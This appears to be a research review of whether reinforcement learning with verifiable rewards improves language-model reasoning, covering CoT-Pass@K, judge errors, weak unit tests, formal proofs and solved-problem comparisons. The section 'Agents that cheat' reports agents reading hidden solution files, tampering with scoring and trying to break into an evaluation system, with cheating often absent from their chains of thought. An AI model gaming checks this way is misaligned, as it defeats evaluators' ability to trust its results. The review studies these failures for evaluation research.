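Suppose training multiplies the probability of every right output by the same factor until no wrong ones remain. Sound chains then rise from 10% to 50% of all outputs, as the theorem predicts, but the share of right answers that come from sound chains stays at 50%. By the end, α and β are both 1, and the reward no longer favours sound reasoning.

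One plausible cause of a rise in this share is that a sound method works on more problems than a particular lucky mistake does, so training across problems reinforces the sound method more often. The theorem considers one problem at a time, so it does not cover this effect.

When Wen and colleagues reproduced the DAPO training, the share of right answers with approved chains began to rise early, and CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved within the first 20 steps. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the fully learned training problems correctly almost every time, but the median share of approved chains on them was only about 0.7. Once every output in a group has the right answer, all the advantages are zero, so rewarding answers cannot remove the remaining flaws in the reasoning.

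The theorem's main assumption fails when flawed reasoning reaches the right answer as reliably as sound reasoning does. The hyperbola argument is an example, since its two mistakes always cancel. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that errors learned in pretraining may appear in chains of thought that reach the right answer, and that RLVR could then reinforce them.

A model may also get the answer with hardly any reasoning. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. Rewarded for the answer alone, the model stopped writing a chain of thought after a few updates and gave only short answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that models can solve many puzzle tasks without a chain of thought, so accuracy can rise while the chain stays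 uninformative.

Other results suggest that RLVR can also work through a different mechanism. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that RLVR improved some models' mathematics scores even when the rewards had no correlation, or a negative one, with the right answer. A reward unrelated to correctness gives sound chains no systematic advantage over flawed ones, so the theorem cannot explain those gains. An improvement after RLVR therefore does not by itself confirm the mechanism Wen and colleagues propose.

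### Replications and rebuttals

Some tasks allow a stricter check without a language model as judge. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* also used a scheduling task, in which the model must find the largest set of activities that don't overlap, then give the number of activities and list them. The number is never above 16, and the base model's pass@k on the number alone quickly approached 100%. When the list had to match the reference, the base model reached only 14% at k = 256, compared with 64% for the RLVR model.

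This supports the central complaint of Wen and colleagues, since the solutions differed greatly despite a near-perfect score on answers. The result did not hold for increasing subsequences, where the trained models were still weak at producing the exact sequence, even compared with the base model. So whether RLVR improves the solution behind the answer depends on the task.

*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) proposes a measure close to CoT-Pass@K. It uses GPT-4o to translate responses into formal logic and classify their errors, then counts a problem as solved if at least one response with the right answer has no errors.

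The most direct replication is *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, which applied the original judging prompt, with small additions, to newer models and problems in three languages. The gap between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 is the share of problems for which at least one of 64 outputs had the right answer but the judge approved no chain of thought. Across four sets of competition problems, this gap averaged 19.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5 models, the family in the original study, and 4.1 points for the more recent Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models.

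The Qwen2.5 result confirms that requiring an approved chain of thought makes a large difference for the older models at the centre of the dispute. For the newer models, CoT-Pass@K differs little from pass@K. That could mean their reasoning is better, but the same audit found that the judges usually missed errors inserted into the chains, so a small difference does not prove that the reasoning is sound.

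Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, argue that much of the apparent gain in sound reasoning may come from how researchers prompt the base model. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that can answer with or without a long passage of thinking first, using a template that turned thinking off. They then tested it on 50 hard problems that the original model had failed in its first 64 attempts with thinking off. The table gives the share of these problems solved within 192 further attempts, with another language model judging the reasoning chains.

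| Model and test setting | Right answer | Right answer and approved chain |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, thinking off | 48% | 16% |
| After training, thinking off | 64% | 52% |
| Before training, thinking on | 60% | 50% |
| After training, thinking on | 66% | 60% |

With thinking off, training added 36 points to the score for approved solutions. Turning thinking on and doubling the token limit added 34 points without any training. With thinking on for both models, the trained model led the untrained one by 10 points (95% interval: 0 to 20). A separate model trained with thinking on led by only 2 points.

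Lin, Fang and Yan conclude that the large gain in CoT-Pass@K is real under the restrictive template but mostly reflects reasoning the model could already do under another one. They exaggerate the contrast somewhat by choosing problems that the model failed with thinking off before this training. The experiment is strong evidence that a prompt can hide what a model can do. However, Qwen3-0.6B had already learned to write long chains of thought, so the result does not show that a purely pretrained model such as Qwen2.5-32B has the same hidden ability.

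### Whether a sound chain exists and how often it appears

Much of the disagreement between Yue and colleagues and Wen and colleagues is about what to count. The hand checks test whether the base model produced any sound chain for a problem, while CoT-Pass@K at moderate K also depends on how often it does so. In the earlier example with one sound chain in 1,024 outputs, the problem counts as solved under the hand check but scores 12.5% on CoT-Pass@128. If a trained model produced 500 sound chains in 1,024 outputs for the same problem, it would lead by 87.5 points at K = 128, but the two models would tie at K = 1,024. Yue and colleagues could accept such a lead at K = 128, since they claim that training makes existing reasoning more frequent.

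The theorem is compatible with that claim too. If s is zero, there are no sound chains to reinforce, and the average advantage of flawed chains is also zero. On a given training problem, the theorem explains how sound chains become more common, but not how the first one appears. A model might still learn a method on some problems and use it to solve others it previously could not. Wen and colleagues say their theorem does not guarantee this kind of generalisation, and they rely on the AIME results as evidence that it occurs.

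The real conflict is over the trained model's lead on AIME at K = 1,024. If the pool contains 1,024 outputs per problem, the trained model cannot lead there merely by producing approved chains more often. On some problems, the judge must have approved at least one of its chains and none of the base model's. But Yue and colleagues found a correct base-model chain on five of the six hard AIME24 problems that they could classify. Their check appears to have used a 7-billion-parameter model, a filtered set of problems and a more forgiving standard, so both findings could be right.

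Even if the judge made no mistakes, finding no sound chain of reasoning in 1,024 outputs would not prove that the base model never writes one. A more direct test would be to draw more outputs on the disputed problems and have mathematicians grade both models' chains without knowing which model wrote them. Wen and colleagues have published their judge's verdicts for both AIME sets, so other researchers have a list of problems to start with.

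## How far the checks can be trusted

With CoT-Pass@K, a larger k gives the model more chances to write a sound chain of thought, but it also gives the judge more chances to approve a flawed one. Every measure that requires at least one success has this weakness, whether the verifier compares numbers, runs unit tests or reads the reasoning.

### How small errors grow with k

Suppose a model never solves a problem soundly, but 5% of its outputs reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. If the judge accepts 2% of those flawed outputs, the chance of a false accept is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 per output. The chance of at least one is then 12% at k = 128 and 64% at k = 1,024, the same as for blind guessing among 1,000 possible answers. CoT-Pass@K was meant to exclude lucky answers, but at large k it can still count many of them, even with a judge that rejects 98% of flawed reasoning.

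The false score in this example would stay below 5% at k = 1,024 only if the judge passed no more than one flawed chain in 1,000. By the zero-success bound, showing this would require testing the judge on about 3,000 flawed chains and having it reject all of them.

False rejects usually do less damage. If a verifier wrongly rejects half of a model's correct solutions, 1,024 samples give about the same coverage as 512 would with a verifier that accepts every correct solution. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that more sampling can make up for false rejects unless the verifier rejects every correct solution to a problem.

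Collecting three verdicts per chain, as Wen and colleagues did, helps much less if the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. The table gives the chance of at least one false accept in 1,024 outputs for the example above. In the last column, the judge still passes 2% of flawed chains on a single verdict, but it would pass half of those every time.

| Rule for passing a chain | Independent errors | Half of the errors always recur |
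|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 64% | 64% |
| Any of three verdicts | 95% | 87% |
| Majority of three | 6% | 41% |
| All three | under 0.1% | 40% |

Repeated judging removes errors that come from randomness in the judge's sampling. It does little about errors that come from the chain itself, as some clearly do, because the chain's wording is the same on every reading. In *C2-Faith* (2026), a test of whether judges notice altered reasoning steps, steps with procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute" were more common among the changes that OpenAI's o4-mini missed, and steps with concrete objects such as fractions and roots were more common among those it caught.

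Wen and colleagues report that at least one of their three rules gave the right result in every difficult case they studied. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a chain with mixed verdicts passes under the "any" rule and fails under the "all" rule, so one of the two must be right. The result shows only that the judge never got all three verdicts wrong in those cases.

A second judge helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems, a model derived "Controlled" from "Operational" and "Dispensers" without citing the rule that connects them. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language-model evaluators all accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves.

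### What human graders found

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used human graders to measure how often right answers come from flawed reasoning, and whether more sampling helps. They tested three general-purpose Llama models and three Qwen2.5-Math models on problems from MATH, Omni-MATH and three years of AIME. They generated up to 256 solutions per problem and compared several ways of searching for or selecting one.

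Annotators read the solutions step by step. They marked a right answer as a false positive if the reasoning skipped essential steps or contained a logical, conceptual or calculation error. They could ignore minor slips that did not affect the answer.

In one response to an AIME problem about sums over pairs of subsets, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct listed steps such as deriving a formula, simplifying it and calculating a ratio, but carried out none of them. It then gave the correct answer, 245. The problem dates from 2022, so the model may have memorized the answer.

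In a much less serious case, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct calculated ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.318 instead of 3.847. The problem needed only the whole-number part, which is 3 either way. Wang and colleagues list this as a false positive, although a more lenient grader could call it a minor slip.

The gap between automatic and human-checked accuracy persisted as the number of samples grew, whichever method the team used. The false-positive rate varied with the model and the benchmark:

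- On AIME, the general-purpose models had much higher rates than the mathematics models. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which skipped steps and made logical errors more often.
- For the largest Qwen model, the rate rose with the difficulty of the benchmark.

False positives affected pass@N, which is pass@k with N samples, the most. Its automatic score was much higher than that of best-of-N selection, but a substantially larger share of the answers counted as correct were false positives, so the gap between the two measures narrowed when humans checked the answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the true limit of repeated sampling is well below the automatic pass@N score.

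This is good evidence that the extra successes at large k are of lower quality than the rest. It does not show that sound solutions are absent, because even when 80% of the correct answers to a problem have flawed reasoning, some are still sound. The study also does not directly compare a base model with its RLVR version, since all six models had been instruction-tuned and none was a newer model that writes long chains of thought.

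The team also tested whether language models could replace the annotators. On a set of 453 solutions, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o all had low F1 scores for spotting the flawed ones.

### Newer judges

More recent judges still made frequent errors in tests from 2026. *SLMJury* (2026) evaluates small language models as judges, and about 60–65% of the errors made by the three best were false accepts. One of the three was Qwen3-8B, from the same family as the judge Wen and colleagues used.

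Larger models also make grading errors. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared model judges with human grading of real students' solutions. Every judge, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, severely misgraded at least 26% of the solutions. Students make different mistakes from language models, so this figure may not apply to model-written chains of thought.

*QEDBENCH* (2026) tests model judges on university-level proofs. When a problem asked for a proof of a false statement in abstract algebra, human graders gave the submitted "proofs" zero, but the model judges missed that the statement was false and gave credit to the invented arguments.

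Another problem in the same benchmark shows how a judge can reject correct work. It required a proof of an "if and only if" claim about minimum spanning trees, which are the sets of links that connect a network with the lowest total weight. One direction of the claim is false. Some advanced models gave a counterexample, and judges deducted marks because the responses did not prove the claim as stated. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored one such response 0.9 out of 1, even though its evaluation described the response's mathematical insight as better than the problem's. If a pass required full marks, and the judge treated every counterexample this way, no amount of sampling would produce a pass.

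False rejects can also distort a comparison between models. *SLMJury* found that judges sometimes reject correct solutions to competition problems because the notation or derivation is unusual. If a base model writes in a less standard way than its RLVR version, such a judge would understate the base model's coverage.

Stronger judges have appeared since these tests and probably make fewer mistakes, but at k = 1,024 even a large improvement may not be enough. A judge that caught all 453 flawed chains in a test could still, at 95% confidence, have a false-accept rate as high as 0.66%, which would produce a false score of 29% in the earlier example.

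### Programs that pass weak tests

Unit tests also let some wrong programs pass, because they check only some of the possible inputs. In an example from Stroebl and colleagues, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list. One generated program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers.

To measure how often incorrect programs pass a benchmark's tests, one study used the original tests from two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier. It then ran the passing programs against the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For most models, it drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and fail the larger set. Most of the difference came from a subset of problems with poor tests.

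Weak tests limit what a user can gain from repeated sampling. Let s be the chance that an output is correct and passes, and f the chance that it is wrong and passes. If a system samples until a program passes and then returns it, the program is correct with probability

s/(s + f),

which does not depend on the number of attempts. A weak model therefore cannot match a stronger model's single-attempt accuracy if its own passing programs are correct less often than that. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that could not match GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling.

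Across a whole benchmark, the share of false accepts can rise with k. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with s = 0.5 and f = 0.001, and half are hard, with s = 0.001 and f = 0.004. With one attempt per problem, about 1% of the passing programs are wrong. With up to 1,000 attempts, stopping at the first pass, about 40% are wrong, because the later passes come almost entirely from hard problems. Stroebl and colleagues observed this rise in real models, steep in some and gradual in others. When they weighted the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined.

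Their ceiling applies to the program a user receives, not to latent capability. On a hard problem in the example, 1,000 attempts have a 99% chance of producing a program that passes the checks and a 63% chance of producing a correct one. Pass@k overstates the model's ability by 36 points, but the 1,000 attempts still often include a correct program.

Weak tests could also help produce a crossover, because weaker models had more false accepts and a base model is usually weaker than its RLVR version on a single attempt. Stroebl and colleagues did not compare base models with their RLVR versions. Yue and colleagues reduced this concern by using the larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ in their coding comparison.

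### Agents that cheat

An agent, a model that takes actions with tools over many steps, can pass a check without doing the task, for example by looking up the answer, reading a hidden solution file or tampering with the scoring program. The safety company Gray Swan measures how often this happens on ordinary tasks. Its test covers 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the newer Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%.

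Even the lowest rate matters at large k. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs on a task has a 64% chance of cheating at least once in 128 runs. Gray Swan also counts actions such as deleting another team's files to free up space as cheating, so not every cheat would fool the task's own check.

For capability tests, the share of passes that involve cheating is the more direct figure. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts passed without cheating. Explicitly banning cheating, with a detailed list of forbidden actions, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still had passes that involved cheating.

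The problem is especially clear on impossible tasks, where any pass must be a false accept. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes one such case. A setup error had made a cybersecurity task unsolvable, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation system. It failed, but more attempts would have given it more chances to get in.

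AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. It found that when models cheated, their chains of thought often contained no mention of it and questioning them did not reliably reveal it, so these two checks are not enough.

Cheating can also make attempts depend on one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. If agents share a record of earlier attempts, one accepted cheat can lead to many more, and the formula for independent attempts no longer applies.

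### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Even a perfect judge of reasoning could mislead if the model did not use that reasoning to reach its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* proposes two measures to test this.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the chain. The researchers cut the chain off after each token and make the model answer at once. Let p_j be the probability it gives to its original answer after the first j tokens, and p_T the probability after the full chain of T tokens. Then

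CIR = the average over j of JS(p_j, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the original answer and anything else. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 from the first token onward, CIR is zero. If the probability stays at 0.1 for the first 90% of the chain and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is about 0.48, using base-2 logarithms.

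Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether the chain contains enough information for someone else to find the answer. Another model receives the chain with the stated answer removed, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if that model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a chain can point clearly to an answer while leaving out steps or containing mistakes.

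The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle and reasoning task. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. Accuracy gains correlated with changes in SR (0.57) but not significantly with changes in CIR (0.17). Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

The researchers then trained the model to answer directly, without a chain. On tasks where RLVR had left both CIR and SR below 0.15, direct answering did about as well, with final accuracy about 5 points higher on average. On tasks where at least one measure was high, training with a chain gave an 18-point advantage. The chains therefore seem to matter on some tasks and contribute little on others.

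CoT-Pass@K is harder to interpret if the model has settled on its answer before writing the chain. A sound chain then does not show how the model found the answer, nor does a flawed one show that the model was lucky. In a matrix-manipulation task, for example, accuracy improved while the chains shrank to vague plans, so a judge of the chains would have missed something the model had learned.

The finding may apply less to competition mathematics, where a model usually needs intermediate calculations to reach the answer. Measuring CIR and SR on the base model's rare successes could test this directly. A high CIR would make it more reasonable to treat the chain as evidence of skill.

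The problem also appears fixable. Training on 64 worked explanations before RLVR raised CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65 on eight tasks where both had been close to zero. Adding either measure to the reward improved the chains without lowering accuracy.

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in models that answer questions about images. As reinforcement learning raised accuracy, the final answer more often disagreed with the conclusion of the model's chain of thought. When the researchers started the chain with a misleading statement, many of the model's correct answers followed chains that reached a different conclusion, so the stated reasoning cannot explain those answers.

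### Formal proof

In a proof assistant such as Lean, the model writes its proof in a formal language and a program checks that every step follows. Stroebl and colleagues call a proof checker an oracle verifier because it never accepts an invalid proof. Its false-accept rate for the theorem as stated is zero at any k. The checker also tests the reasoning itself, so it does not matter whether the model had settled on a result beforehand.

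Lean is therefore useful for comparing a base model with its RLVR version. If the base model overtakes the trained one in Lean, the reason can't be lucky guesses at the final answer or a grader that accepts flawed proofs. However, a base model that fails in Lean may be able to do the mathematics but lack practice in the formal language. Training could then raise coverage at every k mainly by teaching the model to write valid Lean.

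The checker also does not verify that the formal theorem matches the original problem. Wang and colleagues describe translating ordinary mathematics into formal statements as a significant challenge. In Lean, for instance, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A translator who overlooks this can turn a hard problem into an easy one or a true claim into a false one. If a translation contains contradictory assumptions, such as x > 1 and x < 0, every conclusion follows from them.

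A loophole of this kind can again inflate pass@k at large k, since a model needs to find it only once. A false theorem statement lowers pass@k, because no amount of sampling will produce a valid proof. Both errors are much easier to audit than chains of thought. With 30 problems and 1,024 outputs each, people need to check 30 theorem statements instead of up to 30,720 chains. The evaluation program must also reject proofs that add new axioms or use Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

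A valid proof may still be weak evidence of a model's skill if Lean's automated tactics found most of it. These tactics are commands that search for a proof of a step, and a model could solve some theorems by trying one after another. Researchers could measure this the way Yona and colleagues measured guessing, by running a fixed list of tactics on every theorem and counting how many more theorems the model solves than the list does.

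## Which problems are solved

The fourth premise, that the totals reflect which problems each model solves, can be false even when two scores are identical. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions and gave it 256 attempts at each AIME24 problem before and after training. It solved 19 of the 30 problems both times, but only 15 were the same.

To test whether RLVR adds nothing, researchers therefore have to compare solved sets, the particular problems that each model solved at a stated budget.

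### The published lists

Yue and colleagues listed the solved problems for two pairs of models. On AIME24, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 problems and its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a subset of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M solved 23 and its RLVR version solved 20. One of the 20, problem 430, was new, and the RLVR version failed on four that the starting model had solved.

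The lists fit the view that RLVR adds little, but they are short. The base model left only seven AIME24 problems unsolved, so the trained model had seven chances to show a gain. Even if training made 30% of such problems solvable, there would be an 8% chance of the trained model solving none of the seven. The losses are uncertain too, since neither list shows the base model ahead by the six problems that the exact paired test requires.

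Developers already act on comparisons this small. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a base model that solved 20 of 30 problems with 64 samples per problem. The trained model solved 19 of those 20 and none of the other ten, and the team cancelled a planned longer training run. The guide says 30 problems are too few for a tight confidence interval and limits its conclusion to the team's own recipe. But it treats the ten unsolved problems as beyond the base model, although 64 failures are compatible with a per-sample success probability of up to 4.6%.

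### Kept, gained, lost and unsolved

Wu and colleagues made the comparison on thousands of problems, using a method they call empirical support dynamics. They gave the reference model (the model before reinforcement learning) and the trained model the same problems, budget, protocol and verifier, then sorted the problems into four groups:

- kept (P): both models solved the problem
- gained (E): only the trained model solved it
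- lost (S): only the reference model solved it
- unsolved (O): neither model solved it

Three rates summarise the counts:

retention rate = P/(P + S)

discovery rate = E/(P + E)

net change rate = (E − S)/(P + E + S).

The retention rate is the share of the reference model's solved problems that the trained model still solves. The discovery rate is the share of the trained model's solved problems that the reference model did not solve.

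For the first five models, the table combines results from mathematics, factual questions, science, code and logic. Wu and colleagues drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per problem in mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 in the other subjects. The OLMo-2-1B results cover only mathematics, with 256 samples per problem.

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Unsolved | Retention | Discovery | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
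| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 93.2% | 2.0% | −4.9% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 96.9% | 1.0% | −2.1% |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 98.0% | 1.0% | −1.0% |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 99.1% | 0.3% | −0.6% |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 99.1% | 0.6% | −0.3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 88.0% | 9.8% | −2.2% |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2, which had an unusually long training run designed to keep it exploring, lost 175 and gained 48.

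The discovery rate understates gains when the reference model already solves most problems, because few are left to discover. ProRL-1.5B-v2 has a discovery rate of 0.7% on mathematics, but its reference model had solved 1,411 of the 1,547 problems, leaving only 136 unsolved. The trained model solved nine of those 136 (6.6%) and failed to solve 62 of the 1,411 (4.4%). Coverage therefore fell, but the low discovery rate is only weak evidence that training rarely enables a model to solve hard problems.

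The counts also show changes that cancel out in the total. AceReason-7B and its reference model each solved 12 of 50 LiveBench typo-correction problems, but only 10 of the 12 were the same.

Some of the clearest gains were on Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles. On the boxnet task, the first version of ProRL solved 49% of problems with 16,384 samples each, compared with 35% for its reference model. The gap was only 7 points at k = 1. On arc_1d, which involves transforming rows of digits, the trained model solved 68% of problems with 2,048 samples, compared with 57% for the reference model. The trained model also did better at colouring graphs with 20 vertices, but the reference model's coverage on that task rose from 41% at 1,024 samples to 90% at 4,096, so more samples might close the gap.

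ProRL's training included Reasoning Gym data, which taught the model the expected answer formats. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and repaired many badly formatted answers before scoring, so formatting is unlikely to explain the whole lead. They suggest that the reference model could already do the individual steps and that training made it better at combining them. If so, the result doesn't fully support either side of the debate, because training let the model solve problems it previously couldn't by combining steps it could already do.

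Training can also increase coverage overall. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, and separately with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They compared each trained model with the starting model at 256 samples per problem.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning: gained | Fine-tuning: lost | DAPO: gained | DAPO: lost |
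|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AMC23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| MATH500 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Minerva | 28 | 18 | 12 | 34 |
| Olympiad | 49 | 25 | 25 | 61 |
| Total | 97 | 46 | 45 | 110 |

Fine-tuning gained about twice as many problems as it lost, while DAPO lost roughly twice as many as it gained. DAPO still did better on the first attempt at Minerva problems, solving 41% compared with 36% for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has the advantage of showing the model solutions it might never have sampled itself. The comparison suggests that DAPO's losses were not an inevitable result of training this model on this dataset.

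### Two runs of the same model

Gains and losses can also appear when the model has not changed. Suppose researchers run one model twice, with n samples per problem, and treat the second run as the trained model. A problem with success probability p = 1/n has about a 63% chance of being solved in each run. It therefore has about a 40% chance of being kept, 23% of being gained, 23% of being lost and 14% of being unsolved in both runs. A hundred such problems would give a retention rate of about 63% and a discovery rate of about 37%.

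Most of this turnover comes from problems with p near 1/n. At p = 10/n both runs almost always succeed, and at p = 0.1/n the chance of a false gain is about 9%. In general, the chance that the first run fails and the second succeeds is

(1 − p)^n × [1 − (1 − p)^n] = pass@2n − pass@n.

The expected numbers of false gains and false losses are therefore both equal to the number of extra problems the model would solve if its budget doubled, so one can estimate chance turnover from an ordinary pass@k curve.

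*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* gives a coverage curve for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 675 Olympiad problems. Coverage is 75.1% at k = 128 and 78.5% at k = 256, a difference of 23 problems. Two runs of this model with 128 samples per problem would each solve, on average, about 23 problems that the other missed. With 256 samples per problem, the number is probably a little lower because the curve is flattening.

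Wu and colleagues compared fine-tuning and DAPO, starting from the same model. On Olympiad, DAPO gained 25 problems and lost 61, while fine-tuning gained 49 and lost 25. The two counts of 25 are close to what chance alone would produce, and the other two are well above it. The estimate of chance is rough because the two teams used different token limits and different rules for reading answers, although their coverage figures for the starting model at k = 256 differ by only 0.3 points.

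Neither Yue and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report a second run of the same model as a control. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that which problems are solved varies between draws, especially for problems with rare successes. A second run would also capture differences between evaluation runs that are unrelated to training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports that an unchanged base model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% across repeated evaluations.

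The imbalance between gains and losses is still informative, because chance alone should produce about equal numbers of each. ProRL-1.5B-v2's 175 losses and 48 gains would almost never arise by chance, and AceReason-7B's 56 losses and 28 gains would arise about 0.3% of the time. The splits for OLMo-2-1B and Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B could easily be chance. But a real net loss does not show that any particular gain is real. All 48 of ProRL's gains could in principle be problems that the reference model also solves, but too rarely for a success to appear in one run.

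When Wu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with DAPO, the checkpoint at step 30 had gained 13 Olympiad problems and lost 22. The checkpoint at step 300 had gained 5 and lost 61. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large shift towards losses.

### Telling real changes from luck

The number of successes on each problem is more informative than whether the problem was solved at all. Suppose a base model succeeds once in 256 attempts and the trained model never succeeds in the same number. If training had changed nothing, the one success would have been equally likely to fall in either run, so this is hardly evidence that the trained model lost the ability to solve the problem. Five successes for the base model and none for the trained model would be stronger evidence, because if training had changed nothing, the chance of all five falling in the base model's run would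 be only 3.1%.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* applies this test to its own training run. The base model had solved 91 of the lost problems at least twice and 32 of them at least five times. Luck can explain few of those 32, so RLVR did make some problems much harder for the model to solve.

The same study's evidence of gains is weaker. Of the problems that the base model failed 256 times, later checkpoints solved some, mostly early in training. But a second run of the base model would also solve some, so selecting problems it failed creates an apparent improvement. Checking many checkpoints adds more chances for a lucky success. Another experiment in the study avoids this selection effect. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

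A more direct check is to sample the disputed problems again. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, did this for Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. They compared an early and a late checkpoint from one reinforcement learning run and found 33 problems that only the early one had solved. The late checkpoint failed on all 33 again, with up to 2,048 new samples per problem, but solved all 33 control problems within 64 samples. This rules out bad luck as the main explanation for the losses on this task. The same procedure could test gains by drawing thousands of new samples from the base model on every problem that only the trained model had solved.

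Even a real change may be specific to one training run. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared how much each rarely solved problem improved across independent reinforcement learning runs from the same base model. For two base models, an effect shared between runs explained 28% and 36% of a single run's variation across problems, while sampling noise explained 5% and 7%. Most of the rest was specific to the run, so drawing more samples from one trained model cannot show which gains another run would repeat.

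### Counting unsolved problems

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, compared models by their "k-rollout unsolvable problems", the problems a model fails in all k attempts. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions, and a version of the fine-tuned model with further reinforcement learning. Each model had 640 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems. In every pair of models, each solved at least one problem that the other did not, so each stage of training brought both gains and losses. The model with reinforcement learning left more problems unsolved than the model that was only fine-tuned.

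The label "unsolvable" is too strong, because 640 failures don't rule out rare successes and because Deng and colleagues cut off outputs at 8,192 tokens. With a limit of 32,768, Wu and colleagues measured an average output on AIME24 of about 13,600 tokens for the same fine-tuned model and 15,600 for a closely related Skywork model trained from it by reinforcement learning. The shorter limit must have stopped many attempts before they reached an answer, and it probably hurt the model with reinforcement learning more.

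Length limits can also create false gains. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examined problems for which the base model gave no correct answer in eight samples but left some samples unfinished. These problems accounted for about a tenth of the improvement from reinforcement learning where the length limit mattered little, and about a third where it mattered a lot. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the base models solved just under half of the problems in this group that the trained models had solved.

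Reinforcement learning can substantially reduce the number of unsolved problems when it is combined with a teacher's solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models in three rounds. In each round, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what it could solve, then applied GRPO. Across the five models, the number of test problems unsolved after 256 samples fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 of the original 538, which implies that they failed on 38 problems that the models had solved before training.

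These counts do not fully match the paper's own scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the number of unsolved problems falls from 86 to 38 in the problem counts, but the pass@256 scores imply a fall from 53 to 42. Both indicate a gain, but its size is uncertain. Because training used the teacher's solutions, the result also doesn't show what reinforcement learning can discover by itself.

### Sorting problems by the base model's success rate

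To identify which kinds of problems RLVR loses, if any, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) sorts problems into four groups by how often the base model solves them. The right-hand column shows the corresponding number of successes in 256 samples, treating the observed success rate as p.
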